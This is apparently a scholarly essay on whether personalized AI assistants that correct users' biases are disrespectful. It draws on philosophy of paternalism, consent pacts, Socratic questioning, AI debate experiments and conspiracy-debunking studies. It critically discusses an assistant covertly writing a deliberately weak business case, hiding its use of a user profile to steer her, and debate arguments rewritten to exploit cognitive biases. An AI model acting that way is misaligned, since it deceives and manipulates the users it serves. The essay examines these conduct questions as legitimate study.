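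A user model makes it easy to take the objective attitude toward the user. An entry such as "seeks support for decisions already made" describes a pattern in her behaviour, and is useful mainly for predicting what she will do and adjusting for it. Such an entry isn't disrespectful in itself. Galley cites an example from Mark Schroeder, whose wife Maria praises the jasmine vine he is growing. If he attributes her praise to the good mood she has been in since finding a coin in a vending machine, he belittles her. But if she says the vine is growing too slowly, and he attributes that to a bad day at work, he is being generous. Schroeder explains that the most charitable reading of what people do represents them best. An assistant could likewise use a record of late-night messages to excuse a user's curt reply, but using it to discount her opinion of the restaurant would be less charitable.

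In "Bulverism", an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named the uncharitable habit of explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his mother tell his father that he believes a point of geometry only because he is a man. Ezekiel concludes that there is no need to refute people when you can explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis objected that this skips the question of whether the other person is mistaken. If someone thinks he has a large bank balance, the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to do the sum. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis allows a search for psychological causes once the argument has failed on its own terms. A Bulverist also exempts himself. In a line quoted on the blog A Pilgrim in Narnia (2017), he tries to show that "the other man has causes and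 not reasons", and that the reverse is true of himself.

Bias research can seem like a better-evidenced form of what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which is assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why she believes it. A defender of debiasing can fairly reply that someone's habit of skipping contrary evidence is a reason to doubt a conclusion she reached by searching, just as a bathroom scale's tendency to read too low is a reason to doubt today's reading. Lewis would presumably advise weighing yourself again on a better scale, which is right where possible. Telling a user "You have read only good reviews of this" points to a gap in the evidence that she can fill, whereas "You only ever read good reviews" is about her and gives her nothing to check except her own character.

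Explaining someone's belief is riskier when she has personal reasons for holding it. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, considers beliefs that people maintain largely for reasons other than evidence, such as loyalty to friends or family, while also taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. Anyone who wants to change such a belief has three options, and Marshall finds some disrespect in each:

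- Ignoring the personal reasons is insensitive to what the belief means to her.
- Naming them is uncivil, because it tells her that she does not believe this for the reasons she thinks.
- Working on them without saying so is manipulative.

Marshall writes about politics and says he broadly favours persuasion, which he thinks can be justified even when it leaves something to apologize for. Some of the psychological research he relies on, about why people keep their beliefs, may not hold up. But his description could easily fit the woman's restaurant plan, since she may believe in it partly because a friend has asked for her help. An assistant that talks only about profit margins misses this. If it tells her that she is confusing loyalty with a good investment, she may feel it has called her a fool. It could also suggest that lending money tends to ruin friendships, choosing that argument because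 her chats show how much she fears losing this friend.

How an assistant is likely to wrong its user depends on what it knows about her. If it knows nothing, it is mostly limited to being insensitive. An assistant that has read two years of her messages can avoid that, but the same knowledge gives it the means to be uncivil or manipulative.

### The objection to individual profiles

Sunstein argues for personalization on the grounds that help should go to the people who need it. The philosopher Jonathan Quong makes a related argument based on respect. If the state subsidizes visits to a natural park so that people will learn to appreciate nature, Quong thinks this is disrespectful because it treats everyone as unable to appreciate nature without a bribe. A friend who offers you $50 to visit the park is also being paternalistic, but the offer is easier to justify because your friend presumably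 knows you and has thought about your situation.

Turner (2024) disagrees in *Paternalism at a Distance*, and imagines two letters. In the first, an anonymous busybody encloses a ticket to the park and explains that she is posting tickets through doors at random because people in general fail to appreciate nature. You would think her eccentric. In the second, she writes that she has noticed you and several other acquaintances failing to appreciate nature, and includes enough detail to prove that she knows you. Turner finds the second letter far more objectionable, even if the sender came by the information innocently, because it exposes you to someone's scrutiny and forces you to face an opinion of yourself that you never asked for.

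For Turner, detailed knowledge of a person makes paternalism worse, and general rules are better because they single nobody out. A seat-belt law implies that some people are careless without implying that you are. Turner borrows from the philosopher Ian Carter the idea of opacity respect, which means declining to look behind the exterior that people choose to present. We let friends look because friendship is worth the exposure and they let us look back. The relationship, not the information, therefore justifies a friend's interference.

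Turner's argument helps explain why comparing an assistant to a good friend seems wrong. In Mitchell and Douglas's example, a friend may warn Bertha partly because she knows Bertha's typical mistakes. An assistant may have more information about those mistakes than any friend does, but it collected that information while helping Bertha compare cars, and she has no comparable information about the assistant. Online profiling already produces cases like this. Mitchell and Douglas imagine an algorithm that infers Bertha's pregnancy and her indecision from her browsing, then shows her videos by an influencer arguing for one of the options. People can be angry when they discover this kind of attention, as members of a Reddit forum were in 2025 when they learned that researchers had secretly tested AI-written arguments on them.

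One of Turner's reasons is weaker for a private chat. Turner worries that singling people out will make their neighbours think less of them, but nobody else needs to see what an assistant tells its user. *Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024), however, argues that the selection itself is disrespectful, even if the people selected benefit, because it denies their authority over their own good while accepting everyone else's.

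A general rule to warn everyone also has drawbacks, because it wastes the time of people who don't need the warning and, by Quong's reasoning, mildly insults them. How much this matters depends on the warning's length and tone. One line about missing costs would hardly offend an experienced restaurateur, but a page of arguments against investing in restaurants might. An assistant can therefore follow a general rule for brief remarks, but it would need some other justification for a sustained argument.

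### Whether software can disrespect anyone

Most of these objections concern the corrector's state of mind. Tsai's persuader distrusts the person being persuaded, Shiffrin's paternalist regards her own judgement as superior, and Strawson was writing about attitudes. If a language model has no attitudes, these descriptions cannot apply to it. One could conclude that an assistant's corrections are no more insulting than a spell checker's.

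Some of the objections apply whether or not the assistant has a mind. A badly timed argument can interfere with Bertha's thinking, mislead her or leave her worse off. Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software without intentions can wrongfully influence people, and focus first on the people and organizations that create the messages.

The designers decided that the assistant should argue with users like this one, but their attitudes may be hard to determine. Cornell makes the point about a law requiring motorcycle helmets. Some legislators want to protect riders from themselves, others want to cut healthcare costs, and others have received a large donation from a helmet manufacturer. It is hopeless to look for a single intention behind such a law, or behind a product that hundreds of people have worked on.

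The designers have also never heard of the woman. Like Turner's legislators, they have judged only that some people will reason badly. But a helmet law applies without identifying the careless riders, while the assistant searches its users' records and finds her. Because the designers built it to pick people out, they cannot defend themselves by saying they had nobody in particular in mind.

Cornell's own theory avoids the problem by defining paternalism in terms of what an action expresses. An action is paternalistic if it provides some benefit to a person and implies that whoever does it knows better than she does what will benefit her. It is objectionable when that message is insulting, even if nobody intends the insult. For example, a park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect lichen can be paternalistic toward climbers she never thought about, if the ban looks like an attempt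 to keep them safe. The message can be insulting even when it is true, as when someone politely recites nutritional information to people in the queue at McDonald's.

Cornell works out what an action expresses by asking what justifications are available for it, and this test can be used on software too. If an assistant tells everyone that a business case needs projected costs, there is an obvious justification that insults nobody. But if it tells a user to include them "because you tend to overlook problems", the only available justification is that the user reasons badly.

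Under this test, however, an assistant can oddly avoid insulting a user by hiding its use of her profile. Suppose it mentions costs only to users with a record like hers, but doesn't say so. She reads a harmless sentence that anyone might have received, so it expresses no insult, at least until she finds out how the system works. On Strawson's distinction, the secrecy makes things worse, because the assistant is managing her without letting her answer. Disclosing the profile would be more honest but also more insulting. The assistant can avoid choosing between secrecy and insult only by not using the profile for this purpose, or by getting her agreement first.

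Cornell thinks it is arrogant to take offence at every correction, since we all make mistakes. A correction is insulting when it implies that the person making it is superior in general, and persistent gentle pressure can imply this more strongly than a single forceful act. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit has two friends. One, a smoker himself, secretly removes the cigarettes from their luggage before a two-week fishing trip in the wilderness. The other uses no force, but tapes pictures of the smoker's children to the packets, emails photographs of diseased organs and triples the price of cigarettes at the pharmacy he owns. Cornell thinks the first friend may be acting permissibly and the second almost certainly is not.

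An assistant that people use every day is at greater risk of seeming condescending. A user may easily forgive one blunt argument about a restaurant. But if the assistant made small corrections to every plan, year after year, she would conclude that it, or the company behind it, considers her incompetent.

The user may still mind being corrected by software less than by a person. Turner notes that it makes little sense to feel inferior to the state, which doesn't drink Coke or wear a seat belt. Software likewise has no savings and no friends with restaurants to invest in, so she has little reason to feel that it resists such temptations better than she does. But chatbots speak in the first person and remember birthdays, so their corrections are easier to take personally than a sugar tax. Experiments are needed to find out how users react.

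### What this rules out in the restaurant case

The deliberately lukewarm business case is the hardest to defend. It resembles the silent refusal in Shiffrin's carpentry example, except that the assistant also pretends to help. The assistant replaces the woman's judgement with its own without giving her reasons to consider or a chance to reply.

If the assistant argues against the investment by citing her old chats, it is at least being open, but nearly all the other objections apply. It would be explaining her error before showing that she has made one, since it has no figures for the restaurant. The argument also resembles Turner's second letter. The timing is poor because she says she is going to invest, and arguing now implies that she has already decided badly. However, she hasn't yet handed over the money, so the argument could still help her.

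An argument that leaves out her record is easier to defend. If the assistant makes it once, acknowledges that the decision is hers and takes her replies seriously, it avoids most of what was wrong in Peter's case. Davis would still want to know whether she minds. She also asked for a document, and an assistant that argues instead of writing it takes over her task, much as the colleague took over the question. It should at least write the case before it argues.

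A remark about missing costs is easier to defend than any other unrequested criticism, because it concerns the document she asked for help with and is the kind of single, specific addition that Galley finds unproblematic in Peter's case. To satisfy Turner, the assistant should make the remark to every user whose business case lacks costs. But then the remark doesn't depend on the user model, and the assistant is no longer a personalized debiasing assistant, at least in this conversation.

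Writing the plain case does what she asked, and nobody in this debate except perhaps Galley would call it disrespectful. Even Galley's answer would depend on why the assistant left out the costs. If it does only what users ask as a rule, it has made no judgement about her. But if it normally mentions such gaps and omits them here because her record suggests she won't listen, it has treated her as David treated Rebecca.

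Asking the user whether she wants to be challenged would resolve many of these objections, because fully informed consent can remove the disrespect that Marshall describes. But if the assistant asks only people whose records look bad, it has singled her out before she can answer.

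## The case for consent and for aiding reasoning instead of changing conclusions

Most objections to an assistant correcting its user's biases weaken if she asked for the correction, or if the assistant helps her think and leaves the conclusion to her. Several writers on AI advisers hope to keep the benefits of debiasing in one of these ways. The two proposals address different wrongs. A smoker who asks her friends to nag her has agreed to be pushed towards a fixed conclusion, and an assistant that favours no conclusion can still pester someone who never wanted its questions.

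### Asking in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter. Doctors and lawyers call it a "Ulysses contract" when someone with a recurring psychiatric illness agrees, while well, to treatment they may refuse during an episode.

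A user could make a milder pact with an assistant, such as "Whenever I'm about to put more than $5,000 into something, tell me what I'm missing." If the assistant later argues with her, it is not being paternalistic, because she agreed to it. By Cornell's test, it would be insulting for the assistant to argue because she tends to overlook problems, but here it argues because she asked it to in January.

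Ulysses's crew restrained him by force, whereas this assistant would only argue, so it does less harm if it misjudges what the user agreed to. But the comparison is weaker in another way, because Ulysses knew that the song would tempt him, while people tend not to notice their biases and so have less reason to arrange protection. A pact therefore suits biases whose effects people can see afterward. An investor who has held on to losing shares can see the result on a brokerage statement and may well ask for a challenge next time. Someone who skips contrary evidence has less reason to ask, because they never see what they skipped.

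### Forgotten, buried and withdrawn consent

Suppose a user asked her assistant two years ago to counter her biases and has since forgotten. Her consent may still stand, just as a will remains valid after its author forgets signing it. But she can't withdraw consent she doesn't remember giving. The assistant can easily fix this by mentioning her request whenever it acts on it and occasionally asking whether she still wants the arrangement.

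Consent buried in settings is worse, because she may never have meaningfully given it. A company could switch on "personalized insights" by default and say that she agreed. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus imagines everyone receiving different nudges along with a generic notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". He thinks such notices would give people about as much control as cookie banners do.

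Even a user who reads the setting may not know what she is accepting. The philosopher Benjamin Lang points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) that it is hard to predict how an adviser built around one person will behave, which makes informed consent difficult. Lang suggests a cautious default for users with no firm view, in which the adviser makes only factual claims and states them as neutrally as it can.

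Consent can also be too broad. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect future assistants to act on general goals such as "I want to be smarter" by offering insights before the user asks. That goal might allow an assistant to recommend a book, but it hardly covers arguing against lending money to a friend, particularly if the argument draws on old chats. In a useful agreement, the user would at least name the subject and say whether the assistant may use its records.

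The hardest case is a user who withdraws her request. In January she asked the assistant to challenge her, and in June she writes, "Not this time, just write it." If the assistant complies, the agreement fails in the situation she made it for, but if it insists, it overrides a competent adult because of something she said five months ago.

She could settle part of this beforehand. Under the pact, the assistant might remind her once and then comply, or a cancellation might take effect the next day. Waiting a day to switch off objections is a minor inconvenience, provided the assistant still does the work she needs. But the assistant can't tell from any such clause whether she is giving in to the bias or has changed her mind.

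### Lang's anchoring problem

Lang calls this kind of difficulty the anchoring problem, which is unrelated to the anchoring bias in which arbitrary numbers skew estimates. Lang's adviser keeps two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. In Lang's example, a host offers meat to a lapsed vegetarian, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser appeals to her wish to be vegetarian, and she replies that she has no such wish.

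A user who denies holding a value her adviser attributes to her may be right, either because the adviser misunderstood her from the start or because her values have changed. Or she may still hold the value and be denying it to excuse a lapse. An adviser that keeps to her original values ("drops anchor") ignores real changes, while one that accepts whatever she says today ("chases the horizon") also accepts every excuse.

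Lang rejects both as general policies. Values a person has thought about and endorsed should get the benefit of the doubt, but they can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn does the right thing when he helps Jim escape from slavery, even though he believes it is wrong. An adviser that followed Huck's stated principles would have treated his decision to help as a weakness.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other and both give reasons. The adviser might ask whether she ever held a value, what she felt when reminded of it, and what has changed. It may ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, important and poorly explained. She has to show only that her values have changed, not that the new ones are better. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser waits and leaves its models of her unchanged. It may decline to update them, but it may not coerce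 her or veto her choice. Lang also denies that anyone can coherently use personalization to submit to a dictatorial adviser, and compares this to Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery.

For the pact, this means the assistant may ask in June what is different this time. "An accountant has been through the figures" would be a good answer. "I don't feel like it" would justify a reminder, but not a refusal to help. However, she has just asked to avoid being questioned, and a long inquiry into whether she has really changed her mind would challenge her anyway. Her earlier request probably justifies no more than one short question.

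The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that the user and the AI adviser are badly matched in such a conversation. An adviser with perfect recall can always tell the user "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she may find that hard to resist even when the adviser is wrong. In a reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang agrees, and says that she should find it hard to resist. If 30 of her closest friends and relatives told her the same thing, or her own journals showed it, she would have good reason to doubt herself.

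The point about strong evidence is fair, but the comparison makes the adviser's evidence look stronger than it is. The thirty friends are separate observers who have seen her in different settings, whereas the 132 occasions are one system's readings of what she typed. The count also can't show that she hasn't changed, because a real change of mind looks like an outlier at first. The adviser should at least let her read the entries so she can check its claims against them.

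Queloz also worries that whoever controls the adviser could use it to manipulate its user. Lang answers that a properly personalized adviser would take information only from its user. It would still have some commitments that don't come from the user, including a theory of how values change, and Lang suggests disclosing these in plain language. Lang concedes that checking whether a company has built such an adviser is a separate and difficult problem.

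### Boosts and Socratic assistants

A user's consent allows the assistant to challenge her but doesn't determine how it should do so. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from boosts, which is useful for those who want to aid reasoning. People are expected to return to their earlier behavior once a nudge is removed, while a boost is expected to give them a lasting competence. A boost also involves some consent, because the person has to learn a method and choose to use it.

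A standard example of aiding reasoning is turning percentages into counts. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, a test detects 90% of cases, and 9% of healthy people also test positive. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Only 9 of the 98 positives, or about 9%, have the disease, though many people assume that someone who tests positive is probably ill. Anyone who learns this method can use it on the next test without an assistant. Ordinary conversations with AI may not teach a comparable skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations it studied built no lasting skill at telling true from false.

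Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, apply a similar idea to moral decisions. They criticize earlier proposals in which the user ranks her values and the machine recommends whatever fits them. Such a user can accept the advice without understanding how it follows from her values. If the machine broke down, she would decide little better than she did before using it. The machine also gives her no reason to question her values. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) makes this second criticism more bluntly, warning that such an assistant could become an echo chamber.

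In the Socratic version, the user proposes a solution, the machine questions it, and the user decides. The machine can point out a false factual premise, a word used in two senses, or a fallacy in her argument, and it can set out the main positions in the debate. Lara and Deckers see a forerunner in a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who demanded that his doctors stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and others. The program periodically asked them whether to grant his wish, then showed them material that might make them reconsider. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, likewise argues that AI should increase people's capacity to decide for themselves instead of directly influencing what they do.

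One task on Lara and Deckers's list comes close to personalized debiasing. The system would monitor the user's body and surroundings and warn her about conditions that impair judgement, such as lack of sleep, hunger or noise. "You slept four hours last night" is easier to accept than "you ignore contrary evidence", because it concerns her circumstances, which she can do something about. To get these warnings, she would have to accept a good deal of surveillance.

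Lara and Deckers want the system to favour no particular values. Lang doubts that this is possible even for Socrates, since something has to determine which questions he asks. Lara and Deckers's own argument supports this doubt. They say that valuing consistency is a judgement logic cannot supply, yet they want the machine to point out inconsistencies. Few users would mind an assistant that values consistency, but questions about a career or a marriage are likely to involve more contested values.

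### Koralus against nudging by AI

Sunstein hopes that personalization will improve nudges, but Koralus thinks it will make them harder to control. If an AI warns one person about sugar and says nothing to her neighbour, the two have no shared experience to discuss or object to. Koralus also worries that people learn less when choices are made for them. Employees with final-salary pensions had little need to plan for retirement, and were probably less prepared when such pensions became rarer. Enrolling today's employees in a savings plan by default may help them, but could leave them just as unprepared for the next change.

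Koralus asks who would privately buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and infers that many AI nudges make sense only under central control. But people sometimes choose constraints they know they may resent later. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and some people pay for software that blocks distracting websites. Koralus's argument is stronger against nudges that people would not choose for themselves.

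The alternative is to ask questions, and Koralus explains why someone else's question can leave a person's judgement their own. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks about a person who looks at a stopped clock at noon and believes it is noon because the clock shows noon. The belief is true and justified, but most people conclude that it isn't knowledge. You change your mind because of what you now see, no matter who asked.

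Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. For example, a hurried customer usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after an hour's thought. A banner announcing today's most popular dish makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders that instead. The banner removes none of his options, but it leads him to a choice he would not make on reflection.

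Koralus argues that an AI assistant should act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions but accepts that she may answer them differently. The tutor must also know when to stop, because endless questions lead to paralysis. For example, friends enjoying dinner together have no duty to ask whether they would find even better company at another table.

There is a little evidence in favour of questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people identified flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback asked questions than when it explained the flaw. But it is unclear how far this applies to decisions about one's savings, because good decisions are much harder to score than correctly spotting a logical flaw.

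### Adding friction

Some designers prefer slowing the user down to questioning her reasoning at length. *DeBiasMe* (Lim, 2025) describes a prototype for university students that adds pauses at two points. Before a student sends a prompt, the tool flags possible bias in the wording and suggests alternatives, which the student can accept or ignore. After the answer arrives, a diagram links passages to the kinds of bias they may contain. Someone who types "why is it smart to rent" could notice the slant before seeing an answer shaped by it.

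Lim tested an earlier version with expert reviews and think-aloud sessions, which can show whether people understand a tool but not whether they reason better afterwards. Lim also warns that flags may make users defensive. Friction can also change what people do without making them think, as Rieger's search experiment suggested.

### Showing people both sides

An assistant could also present the best case for each side and let the user judge. Researchers have tested this format, known as AI debate, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

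Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after talking to AI. In 448 sessions, two AI debaters argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In another 448, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

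Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats was too small to rule out chance.

The results were different when the adviser contradicted the participant, as a debiasing assistant would. 75% of participants ended up with the correct answer when such an adviser was right, but 51% abandoned a correct answer when it was wrong. Debate corrected between a third and three fifths of initial errors, depending on how confident people had been. A single adviser that is usually right may therefore correct more errors than debate, but debate is more attractive when nobody can be sure that the adviser is right.

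In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a larger study of 507 people divided among five formats. Participants chose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a session with a single adviser, again assigned either answer, produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it still got more than two in five answers wrong. Combining people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, but discussing the debate with one another added nothing.

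A balanced chatbot may also change fewer people's opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced one. These figures favor the disagreeing chatbot if the goal is to change conclusions, but they don't show which chatbot is better for improving reasoning, because they don't measure how well founded the new opinions were.

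*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) questions whether debate protects people from their biases. The researchers had AI debaters argue over who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a prominent early claim. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

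On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a clear effect on its own. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used such a technique, and those who could were less likely to believe that side. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each told in the same order to everyone, so some of this gap may be because some stories were harder to judge.

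The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Still, they conclude that showing users competing arguments would not necessarily protect them from persuasion, and that personalization would create more opportunities for manipulation. An assistant that writes both sides controls their order, length and style. It could give each side equal space and vary which comes first, but it cannot easily make them equally well written.

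### Who chooses the question, and who asks for one

Questions have the same weakness. "What happens if it fails?" and "Will you regret not trying?" are both fair questions about a risky plan, but they steer the user toward opposite decisions. A question can be harder to resist than an argument because it suggests a view without stating anything the user could dispute. Koralus admits that manipulative rhetoric can take the form of questions. Koralus thinks the system must itself be trying to find the truth, and should draw its questions from communities of inquirers that the user chooses to join.

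That helps where such communities agree on what matters, as accountants largely do about business plans, but less with decisions like leaving a job or forgiving a brother. Letting the user list her own doubts first would reduce the steering, but she might omit the considerations she always overlooks.

Ahlstrom-Vij's argument predicts a problem for consent, because people who think they are already fair have little reason to ask for a challenge. The debate experiments can't show how serious this problem is, since everyone in them had agreed to take part and was shown the opposing case. An assistant could ask all its users whether they want objections, ideally during setup, when they have no plan to defend. Some people who would never think to request a challenge might say yes, and asking everyone would single nobody out. Others would still refuse, and a defender of consent has to accept that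 some of them will make mistakes the assistant could have prevented, at least where those mistakes harm only themselves.

### The restaurant case with a pact and with questions

The woman who plans to invest in her friend's restaurant has not agreed to let the assistant argue against her biases. The assistant should therefore write the case she asked for and leave out any argument against investing unless she says she wants one. It may ask whether she wants one, provided it asks every user who is planning a large investment.

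If she had made the pact in January, the assistant could write the case, add its objections and remind her that she had asked for them. If she answered "not this time", it could ask what was different about this investment and then do as she said.

The assistant could aid her reasoning by raising the missing costs as questions. It could ask what her friend expects to pay in rent and wages, and how she would get her own money out after a year. These questions serve the task she set, because a convincing business case would need the answers anyway. They would also send her to the lease and the accounts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest, though careful readers may have been more likely to mention that evidence.

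A full debate would be less useful here. Without figures for the restaurant, both sides would have to rely on general claims about the restaurant business, and three polished rounds could make her feel better informed than she was.

The deliberately lukewarm case remains hard to defend even with her permission. She might agree in advance that the assistant should write weak cases for risky investments, as some people ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. But if she remembered the agreement, she would not take the draft at face value, so the arrangement could work only once she had forgotten it.

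## Whether conversations with AI reduce false beliefs

Some objections to unsolicited correction would hold even if it always worked. Turner's busybody is intrusive whether or not her letter teaches anyone to appreciate nature. The arguments for correction depend much more on evidence that it works. Ahlstrom-Vij's defence requires that correction very probably improve people's beliefs, and Sunstein's requires that it leave them better off. An assistant that disputes a father's false belief about vaccines protects his child only if he changes his mind.

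Most of the relevant experiments concern belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought argument could hardly change. On one popular account, people adopt these theories to meet a psychological need, such as feeling in control of events or feeling unique, and facts don't address that need. People may also dismiss evidence that threatens a group they belong to.

### The 2024 experiments

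Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, September 2024) that conspiracy believers had not heard good enough counterarguments. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and they differ in their reasons for holding it. A leaflet on the moon landings may explain the waving flag to a reader who only cares about the shadows, whereas a language model can answer whatever reason the person gives.

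The first experiment took place in January 2024, with a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, then described in their own words a theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who had not described a conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.

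They then randomly assigned 60% of the believers to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received each person's stated reasons and confidence rating, and was told to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and many of the model's replies were hundreds of words long. The other 40%, the control group, talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Afterwards, everyone rated their confidence in their theory again.

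Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In a second experiment, the researchers left out the list of 15 theories, in case it had suggested ideas to participants, and disabled copying and pasting so that they could not have a chatbot write their answers. The difference was 12.3 points. It was 11 points in a smaller sample from a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention.

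The size of the fall depends somewhat on how one measures it. Participants rated a sentence that an AI had written for them. For 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 standard ones, the researchers could instead compare ratings of the standard wording, and the difference was 12 points.

The model reduced belief in recent political theories about as much as in old ones. Relative to the control group, belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in theories about Covid-19 fell by 11.8. The drop was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, and with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 11.4, the true figure could be close to zero. Belief fell more among participants who trusted AI and public institutions than among those who did not.

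The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if they had all returned to their original belief, a difference of 12.7 points would remain. Few debunking methods have comparable evidence of lasting effects, because few researchers measure belief again after the first day.

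Participants also became more sceptical of theories they had not discussed. Average belief in the 15 standard theories fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of 5.3 points remained two months later. This matters for a debiasing assistant because someone can give up one false belief but keep the bias that led to it, such as a habit of ignoring contrary evidence. Some participants seem to have become more careful in general, but this effect was much smaller than the effect on the theory they had argued about.

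Lasting persuasion is useful only if the model's claims are true. A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims in a set of example conversations, one for each of 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is a good result, but it covers a small share of more than a thousand conversations and doesn't show whether the model omitted true facts that favoured the theory. In 1.2% of cases, participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall, even though the model was instructed to reduce it. But this group was only a couple of dozen people, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

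### The expression of concern and the corrected data

The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes Science, gave the study its Newcomb Cleveland Prize in February 2026. In June the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that it is looking into problems with a paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes two problems. The paper's screening rules did not match those in the published analysis, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the paper's exact values hard to reproduce.

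Signs of the problem appear in the accepted manuscript, which gives the number of believers in the first experiment as 72.2% of 1,055 (about 762) in one place and 774 in another.

The authors investigated after learning of the inconsistencies, reported them to Science and supplied a corrected analysis. They say the new results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that none of the conclusions would change. These are the authors' own assessments, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the site that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

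On 29 September 2026 the team added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They compare with the original as follows:

| | Original paper | Corrected files |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in the first experiment | 774 | 748 |
| Believers in both experiments | 2,190 | 2,094 (748 and 1,346) |
| Believers with ratings before and after | not given separately | 2,044 |
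| Average fall in belief | about 20% | about 20% |
| Persistence | two months | two months |

The corrected sample is about 4% smaller, and that reduction alone could not eliminate a difference of 12 to 17 points. The team also prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, but nothing in the archive shows that Science has finished its evaluation or published a correction. The estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 points are from 2024, and the corrected values may differ slightly.

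The Dartmouth experiments are especially important because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also took part in most of the larger follow-up studies. Those studies used new data, so the error in the 2024 dataset does not affect them, but they share many of the original study's methods.

### What a 20% fall means

The 20% reduction is relative to people's starting belief. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4% in the debunking group and 1.0% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%, so the net effect was closer to 16%.

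The first experiment's figures imply an average starting belief of about 82 out of 100, which the conversation reduced to about 65. On the scale's labels, the average participant went from a little above "probably true" to somewhere between "probably true" and "uncertain". But very different patterns of change can produce the same average. If 100 people all start at 82, the average falls by about 17 points whether everyone drops to 65 and still believes the theory, or 21 people abandon it completely and drop to 0 while the other 79 do not move.

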